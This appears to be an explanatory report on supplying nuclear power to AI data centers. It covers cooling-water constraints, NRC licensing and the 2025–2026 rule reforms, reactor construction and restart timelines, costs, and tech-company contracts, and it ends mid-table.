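Suppose a group of data centers with dry cooling needs 1,000 megawatts on a hot afternoon, when their demand is highest. Evaporative cooling might reduce that by 30%, roughly as at the Louisiana campus. If the reference plant can deliver only 620 megawatts because its river has reached 26.5°C, the data centers are short 380 megawatts with dry cooling and 80 with evaporative cooling. But evaporative cooling uses more water than dry cooling during a drought, possibly from the same river.

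A data center on a large grid does not depend on any one reactor, and reactors on different rivers and coasts rarely all stop at once. A data center that relies on a single river plant is far more exposed to shutdowns. Chooz 2 was off for at least 32 days, or 9% of the year. The IEA suggests that data centers could cut their draw from the grid in 1% of hours, which is less than four days a year. Flexible computing could therefore get a site through a short heatwave, but in a long drought the site would need a grid connection or a large backup supply.

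EDF is offering land for data centers at six of its sites, with a total target of 2 gigawatts. Two of the sites, Loire-sur-Rhône and Creys-Mépieu, are on the Rhône, where heat cut output at three nuclear plants in 2026. France was exporting 10 gigawatts at the time, so it could have supplied all six sites throughout the summer.

Warm, low rivers therefore limit output at some plants for days or weeks, but they have little effect on how much nuclear electricity data centers can get over a year. They affect where companies can build more. A developer that needs constant power would be unwise to put a once-through reactor on a small, warm river, and American regulations mostly prevent this.

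### Ways to save water or avoid cuts

The table compares the main cooling options for the reference plant, with once-through cooling on a river as the baseline. The output losses for the two kinds of tower are yearly averages from 2001 estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency, and losses are larger on hot days.

| Option | Cost | Output lost | Fresh water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet cooling towers | Hundreds of millions of dollars to add to an existing plant | 1.7%, or 0.14 TWh a year | Withdrawal falls by 98%; consumption rises from about 1.0 to 2.5 m³/MWh |
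| Seawater | Depends on finding a coastal site | None, apart from blocked intakes and very warm seas | Saves all of it |
| Treated wastewater, with wet towers | About $5 million a year for the water, plus towers, a pipeline and more treatment | 1.7% | Saves nearly all of it |
| Dry cooling | Typically three to five times as much as wet towers | 8.5%, or 0.69 TWh a year | Saves nearly all of it |

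**Cooling towers** are easier to build into a new plant than to add to an old one, whose owner has to find space for them and rebuild much of the pipework. When New Jersey asked for towers at Oyster Creek, a 640-megawatt plant, its owner Exelon said they would cost more than $600 million. The state and Exelon agreed to close the reactor early instead.

If a plant already has cooling towers, the operator can also cool the water they discharge before it reaches the river. EDF does this at Civaux, on the small Vienne river, and plans to do the same for new reactors at Bugey. This avoids some heat-related shutdowns but saves no water. EDF's plan for adapting to climate change, which also covers its dams and island operations, will cost €8.7 billion over 15 years. That is less than 0.2 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, even if the full cost is divided over nuclear output alone.

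A reservoir is a better way to deal with low flow. The reference plant would need about 3.6 million cubic meters of stored water, the volume of a fairly small lake, to replace what its towers evaporate over 60 dry days. Cattenom has an upstream reservoir for this purpose but still stopped a reactor in 2026.

Coastal plants don't run short of cooling water, but their intakes still kill larvae and can clog. Jellyfish stopped three reactors at Gravelines in August 2025. EDF now tracks the swarms and has an agreement with fishermen to push the jellyfish away from the plant if necessary. A swarm usually interrupts output for hours or days, not for weeks as a drought can.

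**Treated wastewater** cools Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant of about 4 gigawatts in the Arizona desert with no river, lake or sea nearby. A pipeline almost 60 kilometers long brings the water from sewage treatment plants in the Phoenix area. Palo Verde removes more of the minerals and then reuses the water in its cooling towers many times. The remaining water goes to evaporation ponds, so the plant discharges nothing to a river.

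Palo Verde consumes about 76 million cubic meters of water a year, or 2.4 per megawatt-hour, which is no less than other plants with cooling towers. Its advantage is that it uses city wastewater, which remains available in a drought and is undrinkable without further treatment. Under a 2010 agreement, the cities were to receive about $1 billion over 40 years for up to 99 million cubic meters a year, or roughly 25 cents per cubic meter. The reference plant would need the wastewater of about 120,000 homes. Other cities could supply reactors in the same way, and many data centers are near large cities. But dry cities increasingly want to purify their wastewater for drinking or store it underground, so the price is likely to rise.

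**Dry cooling** passes the waste heat directly to the air. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, the reference plant has to move about 135 tons of it every second, which takes huge radiators and either many fans or a very tall tower. The condenser also runs hotter on a warm day. If it runs at 60°C instead of 35°C, the maximum theoretical efficiency falls from 45% to 40%, so a light-water reactor would lose about a tenth of its output when electricity is most valuable.

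With dry cooling, the reference plant delivers about 0.55 TWh less electricity a year than with wet towers. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that is $33 million a year to save 20 million cubic meters of water, or about $1.65 per cubic meter before counting the equipment. Palo Verde's wastewater is much cheaper, so dry cooling makes most sense where no other water is available at a reasonable price.

### Small reactors that claim to need little water

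Some developers of small reactors advertise low water use, which can mean either that the core isn't cooled by water or that the plant evaporates little of it. A reactor cooled by sodium, salt or helium has no water in its core, but if it drives a steam turbine with a wet cooling tower, it evaporates water like any other plant. Only dry cooling or a turbine that releases its heat to the air avoids this.

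NuScale planned dry cooling for its first American project, in Idaho, and expected it to cut water use by about 90% and electricity output by 5–7%. The project's customers canceled it in 2023 because of rising costs. Holtec says its small light-water reactor can also use air-cooled condensers. Westinghouse says eVinci, a reactor of about 5 megawatts, needs no cooling water because air both drives its turbine and carries away its heat. EDF says its turbine subsidiary, Arabelle Solutions, is working on a "waterless turbine concept". None of these designs has run commercially, so the claims rest on calculations and component tests.

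There are good reasons to think dry cooling would work, though. South African coal plants of more than 4 gigawatts use it, and so did Germany's THTR-300, a 300-megawatt helium-cooled reactor, in the 1980s. Reactors that run hotter would also lose less output. With steam at 565°C, warming the condenser from 35°C to 60°C lowers the theoretical ceiling on efficiency by about 5%, half the loss of a light-water reactor. A small plant can also fit its radiators on a site more easily than a large one. The water savings are credible, but buyers should ask for the plant's guaranteed output on the hottest day of the year as well as its average output.

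## How much does licensing slow new reactors, and what is being changed?

Licensing slows new reactors, but usually by less than construction does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took 16 to 27 months to approve construction of four recent reactor projects, and such projects then take several more years to build. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 23, 2026. The NRC missed the November deadline, and the largest changes, which cover reactor licensing, radiation and environmental review, are still proposals.

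### From application to operation

A company usually talks to NRC staff for a year or more before it applies. The application describes the reactor, the site, possible accidents and the equipment that would control them. The staff takes about two months to check that the application is complete enough to review.

Two reviews then run at the same time. In the safety review, engineers test the company's calculations, such as those showing what would happen if a cooling pipe broke, and ask for more information where they are not satisfied. They publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation. In the environmental review, another team studies the effects on water, wildlife and neighbors and compares the plant with the alternatives. This team does not have to study long-term waste storage again, because the continued storage rule covers it.

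The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that Congress established by law in 1957, also examines the design. Its advice does not bind the NRC, but the staff normally answers it in writing.

The law requires a hearing before the NRC permits construction, even if nobody objects. In an uncontested case, the commissioners question their own staff's work. Opponents can also ask for a contested hearing, in which a panel of judges considers specific objections. To get one, they must show that the plant could affect them and that they have a real dispute with the application.

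If the commissioners approve, the company can build the reactor while NRC inspectors check the work. The company may then need a second license, depending on which set of rules it chose.

### Two-step licenses, combined licenses and Part 53

The oldest licensing route is Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. A company first gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then applies for an operating license based on the final design. It can start building before it has settled every detail, which suits new designs, but it may spend billions of dollars on a plant that never gets permission to run. If a finished plant cost $10 billion and its owner had borrowed the full amount at 7%, each year of waiting would add $700 million in interest.

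Part 52, which dates from 1989, reduces this risk with a combined license to build and operate. The company settles nearly all the design in advance, and after construction it has to show through a long list of agreed inspections and tests that the plant matches the license. The NRC can also certify a standard design once for use at many sites. Fermi America is using Part 52 for four large reactors at a planned data-center campus in Texas, and the NRC issued a draft environmental review of them in October 2026, according to Headwaters Wire.

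The disadvantage is that changes during construction become harder. At Vogtle in Georgia, workers placed steel reinforcing bars in a foundation differently from the certified design, and the owner had to get its license amended before pouring the concrete.

Both routes contain rules for water-cooled reactors. One rule requires the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below about 1,200°C in an accident, but some molten-salt reactors dissolve the fuel in the salt and have no such tubes. Developers of these designs have had to ask for exemptions or explain why a rule doesn't apply. Part 53, which the NRC published on March 30, 2026, instead sets safety goals that any type of reactor can meet. The developer identifies possible accidents, estimates how likely and how harmful they are, and shows that the plant can keep the risk low enough. Congress requested these rules in 2019, so they did not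 come from Trump's order. Companies can still choose the older routes.

### How long recent reviews took

The table counts from the company's application to the NRC's approval.

| Project | What the NRC approved | Applied | Approved | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Construction and operation | March 2008 | February 2012 | 46 |
| Kairos Power's Hermes, Tennessee | Construction of a test reactor | September 2021 | December 2023 | 27 |
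| Kairos Power's Hermes 2, Tennessee | Construction | July 2023 | November 2024 | 16 |
| TerraPower's Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | Construction | March 2024 | March 2026 | 23 |
| X-energy's Long Mott, Texas | Construction | March 2025 | By November 10, 2026 | At most 19 |

Reviews have become faster, but by less than the table suggests. Vogtle's license covered operation as well as construction, while the other four projects still needed operating licenses when they got their construction permits. Kairos could also reuse much of its first application for the second.

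At Kemmerer, the NRC spent about two months deciding whether to accept the application, 18 months on the safety evaluation and three months reaching a final decision. TerraPower hopes to finish the plant around the end of 2030, about 81 months after it applied, so the review would account for 28% of that time. Part of the review overlapped with construction, because the company began work on the non-nuclear buildings in June 2024.

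Vogtle 3 began commercial operation in July 2023, 184 months after its owner applied for a license. The review took 46 of those months, or 25%. If it had taken 18 months and nothing else had changed, the reactor would have started 28 months sooner, cutting the total time by 15%.

For the reference plant, each month of delay means about 0.67 terawatt-hours of lost electricity, enough to run a 100-megawatt AI data center at full power for about nine months. A slow review can therefore delay power if the company is otherwise ready to build, but often it isn't. Kairos, for example, poured the first safety-related concrete for Hermes 17 months after getting its permit.

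The best evidence that licensing has not been the main obstacle is the number of unused licenses. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licenses for 14 large reactors, and companies have finished two. Cheap gas, weak demand for electricity and high construction costs stopped most of the others.

### Who causes the delay

An applicant can lose months before the NRC has a complete application to review. NuScale needed a second approval because it had raised the output of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts. It submitted its current design at the end of 2022, but the NRC did not accept the application until July 2023, after the company had supplied missing information, and approved the design in May 2025. Completing the application therefore took about seven of the 29 months.

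NuScale's original design is an example of delay by the regulator. The NRC finished its safety review in August 2020, about three and a half years after accepting the application. It then took another 29 months to issue the regulation certifying the design.

Oklo applied in March 2020 to build and operate a small fast reactor. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022 because the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents and safety equipment, so a strict deadline would only have led to an earlier refusal.

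Responsibility for delays is harder to divide when the design changes during the review. Vogtle's license depended on an amended version of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. In 2009 the NRC told Westinghouse that it had not shown the building around the reactor could withstand the required loads, and the company had to revise and test the building's design. The review took longer both because the NRC objected and because Westinghouse had submitted a design that did not yet meet the requirements. The NRC certified the amended design in December 2011 and licensed Vogtle less than two months later.

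### Trump's order of May 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), on May 23, 2025. It sets a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and names artificial intelligence among the industries that need the power.

The order tells the NRC to set two main deadlines: at most 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. The NRC could pause these deadlines only if the applicant was at fault. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, so the order also calls for fixed caps on its fees. The agency could not charge for hours that took a review over the cap.

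The NRC adopted 12- and 18-month schedules, effective from the date of the order, and later set fee caps that took effect in August 2026. But according to the NRC, its schedules end at the final safety evaluation, while the order's deadlines apply to the final decision. Measured to the final decision, Kemmerer's review took about five months longer than the order allows.

The order also required the NRC to revise its rules wholesale. The agency had to publish proposed rules within nine months, by February 23, 2026, and final rules within 18 months, by November 23, 2026. It could not repeal the requirements for licenses, hearings and the expert committee, because Congress wrote them into law.

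### What is final, proposed and late

The NRC published its largest proposals, on environmental review, radiation and reactor licensing, in July 2026. In March, its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* had listed all three for April, which was already two months past the order's deadline. White House review was one cause of the delay. By June 12, the environmental proposal had been there for 84 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors.

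The table shows the most important rules as of December 5, 2026. The expected dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which is from September, so the dates may have slipped further.

| Rule | Status | Final version expected | Days past the order's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee caps | Final, in effect since August 17 | – | – |
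| Use of DOE and military reactor data | Final, announced October 22 | – | – |
| Contested hearings | Final, announced October 30 | – | – |
| Role of the expert committee | Issued in November, not yet in effect | – | – |
| Microreactors | Proposed May 1 | January 26, 2027 | 64 |
| Environmental review | Proposed July 7 | February 8, 2027 | 77 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed July 15 | February 17, 2027 | 86 |
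| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed July 16 | February 26, 2027 | 95 |
| Further licensing and operating changes | Proposed in September | March 31, 2027 | 128 |

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh has said that the overhaul of the agency's rules will continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

DOE and the military can authorize some reactors without an NRC license. Under the October rule, a company that later wants to sell a commercial version can use the earlier authorization, including test results and safety analyses, in its NRC application. It must explain how that material meets the NRC's requirements and address any differences in design, site or hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls the rule the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency completed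 under the order.

The final rule still requires the NRC to reach its own conclusion about reactors that DOE or the military has tested, which makes it more cautious than some people feared. In July 2025 E&E News reported that a member of DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" such reactors. In November the NRC published guidance to help companies plan DOE tests whose results it can use.

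**Contested hearings** could take years, partly because the judges often waited for the NRC staff to finish its review. Under the new rule, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the judges accept an objection, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC will put each case on one of three tracks and aims to finish most in about a year. Gayed, who writes for investors, says in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (2026) that the evidence stage should shrink from nine months or more to about four. The rule saves no time when no one raises an objection the judges accept. It could also make opponents prepare their case before the staff has published its full analysis.

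The November rule limits the expert committee's reviews to what the law requires and to important safety questions, especially "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The change ends mandatory committee review for 85 license renewals, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). Many advanced reactors are the first of their kind and should still get a full review, so the rule will probably save more time for repeat projects.

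The NRC issued this as a direct final rule, skipping the proposal stage. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) explains that the agency can do this when it expects no controversy. The public can comment until December 17. The rule is due to take effect 75 days after publication, but significant objections could stop it. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule.

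According to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026), the July proposal covers licensing, safety oversight and siting in 553 pages. A 339-page proposal in September would let approvals of standard designs last indefinitely, give operators more freedom in staffing control rooms, change the earthquake requirements and require fewer reports of non-emergency events. A separate proposal would create a simpler route for microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory and transport to a site. Data centers would benefit most if a company could get a design approved once and then license many copies with little new review.

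The July proposal would narrow what the NRC has to study in an environmental review. In 2023, Congress had already limited full environmental studies by federal agencies, generally to two years and 150 pages. The safety review usually takes about as long as the environmental review, so shortening only the environmental review would not always produce an earlier license.

### The radiation proposal

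The radiation proposal is among the most disputed. The NRC's present rules assume that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. This is the linear no-threshold model. A common estimate is that one sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying from cancer. If a million people each received 0.01 millisieverts, the model would predict

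1,000,000 × 0.00001 sieverts × 0.05 = 0.5 deaths.

A model in which small doses are harmless would predict no deaths. No study could detect half a death among a million people, so nobody can settle the question by observation at doses this low.

The NRC limits the public's dose from a licensed site to 1 millisievert a year. Because it assumes that smaller doses also carry some risk, it also requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the agency wants to replace this standard with "clearer, more objective requirements", set well below the levels linked to known health effects. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, has long opposed the existing standard.

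The linear model has more scientific support than Trump acknowledges in the order, where he says it lacks a sound scientific basis. In a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, deaths from solid cancers rose with radiation dose, including at fairly low doses. The NRC reviewed the evidence in 2021 and kept the model.

A better argument for changing the rule is that an operator might spend a lot to avoid a dose too small to matter, and with a fixed limit it would know when it had done enough. But the change would probably do more to cut the cost of running plants than to speed up the licensing of new ones.

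### DOE's own reactors

In another May 2025 order, Trump set a goal for DOE to have at least three advanced reactors reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026. DOE authorizes these test reactors itself, so they do not need NRC licenses.

Four reactors reached criticality in time, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The first three were Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 and Deployable Energy's Unity. Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X followed early on July 4, eight months after the company broke ground in Idaho.

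This is a real achievement, and several skeptics had expected the program to miss its target. It shows that small companies can build a test reactor quickly on a government-approved path. However, Aalo-X reached criticality at "zero power", meaning it produced almost no heat. Such a test can confirm calculations of how neutrons behave, but it cannot show that the cooling system works at full power, that the materials last for years or that the plant can make electricity reliably. These are among the things the NRC and a data-center customer most need to know.

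Small reactors could still be years from supplying a meaningful amount of electricity, according to experts cited in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026). The companies will generally need NRC licenses to sell power to ordinary commercial customers. The October rule will help them only to the extent that the NRC can use their DOE tests to answer its questions.

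### The case that review was too slow

Trump's order makes this case most bluntly. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that were later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the NRC, saying it tried to remove even remote risks without considering the downsides of having less nuclear power, and earned more in fees when reviews took longer.

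The 12 unused licenses are a strong reply, since the NRC approved those reactors and their owners chose not to finish them. But counting licenses leaves out the companies that never applied. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for certification, and an investor facing that bill and an uncertain wait might choose gas instead. Rules for water-cooled reactors also burdened the designs that now attract most of the technology companies' money. So the old process probably discouraged some projects, although nobody can say how many.

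The NRC may not have needed a complete rewrite of its rules to speed up. The agency approved Hermes 2 in 16 months, half a year before Trump signed the order. It also finished its reviews of Kemmerer and Long Mott before most of the new reactor rules were final. Better applications, early meetings and firm schedules seem to account for much of the speedup, though political pressure may have helped too.

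### The case that speed and politics weaken safety

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, argues that the NRC rushed its review of Kemmerer. He objects in particular that the plant will lack the thick, airtight containment building of a conventional reactor. TerraPower responds that liquid sodium works at low pressure and that several other barriers would hold back radioactive material. The NRC's staff found the approach acceptable for a construction permit and will examine the final design before the agency decides whether to grant an operating license. By then TerraPower will have spent billions of dollars, which will make it harder for the NRC to refuse.

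The broader worry is that the White House now has too much influence over the NRC. Since February 2025, even independent agencies have had to send their significant rules to the White House for review. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former NRC chairman, before his term ended. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC.

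Nieh rejects this. He told Murphy that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, like other executive agencies, but still makes its own regulatory decisions. On the 18-month target, he said that "we will not issue a decision if it's not safe" and that his staff would take more time if they needed it.

White House review applies to general rules, not to decisions on individual reactors, and no evidence has emerged that the White House dictated the outcome of a license. Congress also told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, so the push for efficiency did not begin with Trump. But commissioners vote on licenses, and they know that the president has already removed one of them. The threat of removal can affect their decisions without anyone giving an instruction. Nieh can speak for his own judgment, but outsiders cannot check how much the threat influences the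 other commissioners.

The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted, and the regulating half became the NRC. The 2025 order tells the NRC to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission, though it does not recombine the two halves.

Japan's experience shows how a weak regulator can hurt the nuclear industry. A parliamentary commission found in 2012 that regulators had been too close to the company that ran the Fukushima plant and had failed to make it prepare for a large tsunami. By May 2012 every Japanese reactor had stopped, including those the tsunami had not hit, and many stayed shut for over a decade while the government tried to restore public trust. An American accident might not have the same result, but technology companies signing 20-year contracts need the public to accept reactors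 for at least that long, so they have a reason to want a regulator that can refuse a license.

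## How long does it take to build or restart a reactor?

The newest large American reactors took more than ten years to build, and restarting a closed reactor takes about three. *Beyond the Hype*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026), puts the usual time from first planning to operation at 10 to 15 years. A technology company that orders a new reactor today will probably get no electricity from it until well into the 2030s. Developers build data centers in one to three years, and more than 700 were already under construction in the United States in March 2026.

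| Route | Example | Time to first power |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a running plant | Meta and the Clinton plant, Illinois | None, but no new power |
| Uprate | Meta and Vistra, Ohio and Pennsylvania | Usually several years |
| Restart | Crane, Pennsylvania | September 2024 to mid-2027, if on schedule |
| First reactor of a new design | Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | March 2024 to 2031, if on schedule |
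| Large reactor | Vogtle 3, Georgia | March 2008 to July 2023 |

The last two rows count from the license application, and the restart counts from its announcement.

A contract with a running plant is quickest because nobody has to build anything. At the Clinton plant, Meta buys only the credits for carbon-free generation, and the electricity still goes to the regional market. But the deal persuaded the owner, Constellation, to keep open a plant it might have closed in 2027.

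Engineers can uprate a reactor, safely increasing its output, by fitting larger turbines, pumps or other equipment. Constellation and Google have agreed on $4.3 billion of uprates to add 890 megawatts, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. That is about $4,800 per kilowatt, less than a third of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt, and the added capacity is larger than that of any reactor now being restarted. But the output each plant can add is limited, and the federal goal for uprates at all American plants is 5 gigawatts.

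### What went wrong at Vogtle

In 2008 Georgia Power and its partners ordered two AP1000 reactors of about 1.1 gigawatts each for the Vogtle plant near Augusta. They were the first reactors both started and finished in the United States in more than 30 years.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 in service | April 2016 | July 2023 |
| Unit 4 in service | April 2017 | April 2024 |
| Total cost to all owners | $14 billion | About $35 billion |

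The project finished about $21 billion over budget. Pendleton and Schuessler put the overrun at more than $30 billion, but that is close to the project's total cost.

Construction began before Westinghouse had finished the detailed design, so the drawings kept changing while crews worked from them. The schedule also relied on large modules from a factory in Louisiana. Many arrived late, with faulty welds or missing paperwork, and workers had to repair them at the site. The companies in charge argued over who should pay, and the lead builder changed twice.

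In March 2017 Westinghouse went bankrupt, mainly because of its losses at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a matching project in South Carolina. Summer's owners abandoned the project four months later, after spending about $9 billion. At Vogtle, a sister company of Georgia Power took over and hired Bechtel to lead construction. The pandemic then reduced the workforce, and in 2021 inspectors found that crews had installed some safety cables incorrectly, which led to more rework.

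Most of these problems came from design, manufacturing and management, not from licensing.

### Builds in China and South Korea

| Reactor | First concrete | Commercial operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, United States | March 2013 | July 2023 | 124 |
| Vogtle 4, United States | November 2013 | April 2024 | 125 |
| Sanmen 1, China | April 2009 | September 2018 | 113 |
| Zhangzhou 1, China | October 2019 | January 2025 | 63 |
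| Shin Hanul 1, South Korea | July 2012 | December 2022 | 125 |

Sanmen 1, the world's first AP1000, took almost as long to build as the American ones. Zhangzhou 1 uses a Chinese design, the Hualong One, which crews had already built elsewhere. China starts several reactors every year, so its factories stay busy and its workers keep their skills. State banks also lend to the builders at low interest rates. Chinese reactors cost roughly $3,000 per kilowatt, compared with almost $16,000 at Vogtle, though lower wages account for part of the difference and outsiders cannot audit the Chinese figures.

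South Korea once built reactors nearly as fast. Its recent projects slowed after investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts, and after regulators added safety reviews.

### How delay raises the cost

A builder pays interest for years before a reactor earns anything. Suppose that the reference plant costs $8 billion before interest, its owner spends the money in equal amounts at the end of each year, and it borrows everything at 7%. The debt on completion is

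yearly spending × ((1 + 0.07)^years − 1) ÷ 0.07.

For construction over five and ten years, that gives

5 years: $1.6 billion × 5.75 ≈ $9.2 billion

10 years: $0.8 billion × 13.82 ≈ $11.1 billion.

The slower project costs $1.9 billion more even though it uses the same steel and labor. If the owner instead spends everything in the first five years and then waits five more for the plant to start, the debt grows to $12.9 billion. Real delays usually add labor and repairs too, as they did at Vogtle.

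Repaying the reference plant's $9.2 billion cost over 30 years at 7% interest would take about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Vogtle's cost per kilowatt, the plant would cost nearly $16 billion, and repayment would take about 16 cents. The difference would add about $50 million a year to the electricity bill of a 100-megawatt AI data center. The data center's servers cost around $3 billion, or $600 million a year if they last five years, so a technology company could afford even Vogtle's electricity. A seven-year delay, or a cancellation like Summer's, would be a bigger problem for the company.

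A regulated utility passes much of this risk to its customers. In *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout*, The Capitol Forum says the overruns at Vogtle have made that politically difficult, and it doubts that anyone would pay for new plants if technology companies did not.

### Forgings, turbines and workers

The vessel that holds a large reactor's core is a steel cylinder more than 4 meters wide, with walls about 20 centimeters thick. Manufacturers forge it from ingots that can weigh several hundred tons, because larger pieces need fewer welds. Only a few companies in Japan, South Korea, China, France and Russia can forge the largest parts. The United States has none, and Vogtle's vessels came from South Korea.

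A faulty forging can take years to deal with. In 2015 France's nuclear regulator announced that the steel in the lid and bottom of the reactor vessel at Flamanville 3 contained too much carbon. EDF spent years proving that the vessel was strong enough, and the regulator still required it to replace the lid later.

Turbines also limit how quickly reactors can be built. Steam from a light-water reactor is cooler and wetter than a coal plant's, so the turbine has to be much larger for the same output, and few companies make them. Suppliers of pumps, valves and cables also need a nuclear quality program, with records that trace each important part back to the raw material. Many American suppliers dropped their programs when orders became scarce.

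Small reactors need smaller forgings and turbines, but they may not save much labor at first. Vogtle had about 9,000 workers on site at its peak, or 4,000 per gigawatt. TerraPower's 345-megawatt plant at Kemmerer is expected to have up to 1,600 (Meadows, 2026, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*), or about 4,600 per gigawatt.

The Trump administration wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. If companies built them at the same time in pairs like Vogtle's, they would need about 45,000 workers on site at the peak. Pendleton and Schuessler report that the government has announced an $80 billion partnership with Westinghouse to build new reactors. At Vogtle's cost, $80 billion would pay for four or five reactors. DOE has also started lending money for parts that take years to make, so that manufacturers can begin before a project is fully ready. This could save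 time, but the parts are useful only if someone finishes the project.

### Three restarts

Owners are trying to bring back three closed American reactors with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts.

| Plant | Capacity | Buyer | Closed | Earlier target | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | Two groups of rural electric cooperatives | 2022 | Autumn 2025 | Fuel loaded, tests still to come |
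| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Microsoft, for 20 years | 2019 | 2028 | Owner expects 2027; needs NRC approval |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Google takes most of it, for 25 years | 2020 | Early 2029 | Target unchanged; needs NRC approval |

The Palisades restart is the furthest along and has had the most trouble. In 2024 inspectors found signs of cracking in 1,163 of the 16,000 tubes in its steam generators, far more than expected (Slaymaker, 2024, *Palisades steam generators require repair before restart*). A leaking tube can let radioactive water from the reactor into the steam that drives the turbine.

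The owner, Holtec, chose to cover the cracks by sliding a metal sleeve into each damaged tube. Blocking the tubes would have reduced the heat that the steam generators could transfer, and replacing the generators would have taken much longer. In January 2025 Holtec hoped to restart that autumn, although NRC engineers doubted the schedule, according to Energy Central. Holtec applied for permission to use the sleeves in February and was still sending the NRC supporting documents in October, according to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant*. The NRC then approved the method.

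Holtec also had to replace parts of the reactor's lid. By July 2026 it had finished the major repairs but still had more than 5,000 smaller jobs to do, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026). Workers began loading fuel in late August and stopped in September, when a fuel assembly tilted after the loading machine released it. Engineers designed and built a machine in two weeks to retrieve it.

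At the end of October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said Palisades might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, 2026). By November 30 it had not restarted. All 204 fuel assemblies were in place, but the reactor was in "cold shutdown", with its water below 93°C and at atmospheric pressure (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the water, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Palisades is therefore more than a year late, and each year of delay means about 6.5 terawatt-hours less electricity.

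Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, looks more promising. Its steam generators date from 2009, and Constellation has reported no fault like the one at Palisades. The company plans to spend about $1.6 billion and has a $1 billion federal loan. NRC officials said in July that Crane was on track to restart in mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). By late September, the NRC had finished its environmental review but had not yet approved an exemption and three license changes that the restart needs (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026)). Constellation has federal approval to transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from another plant to Crane.

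Duane Arnold shut down early after a storm in August 2020 damaged its cooling towers, and its owner, NextEra, has to rebuild them. DOE closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion for the restart in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026).

Restarting a closed reactor is faster than building a new one, but it can still take years. Palisades had been idle for only three months when Holtec started to look at reopening it, and the work has still taken years. Inspections can also find expensive faults in old equipment. Few suitable reactors are left, and CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable* concludes that restarts can add little more capacity and that the more important question is whether the industry can build a new reactor.

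### Contracts for new reactors

Pendleton and Schuessler counted about 13 gigawatts of nuclear agreements by four large technology companies as of March 2026. They calculate that these would supply 102 terawatt-hours a year, less than 20% of projected demand from American data centers in 2035. That figure overstates the new supply, because about 5.2 of the 13 gigawatts come from reactors that already run. The rest would supply about 11% of the projected demand.

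New reactors make up 6.6 gigawatts of the total. The table combines the study's description of them with the permits the NRC has issued.

| Companies | Plan | Money | License | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos Power | 50 MW in 2030, 500 MW by 2035 | A utility will buy the first 50 MW to help supply Google; price undisclosed | Construction permit for the first 50 MW | Under way on a smaller test reactor |
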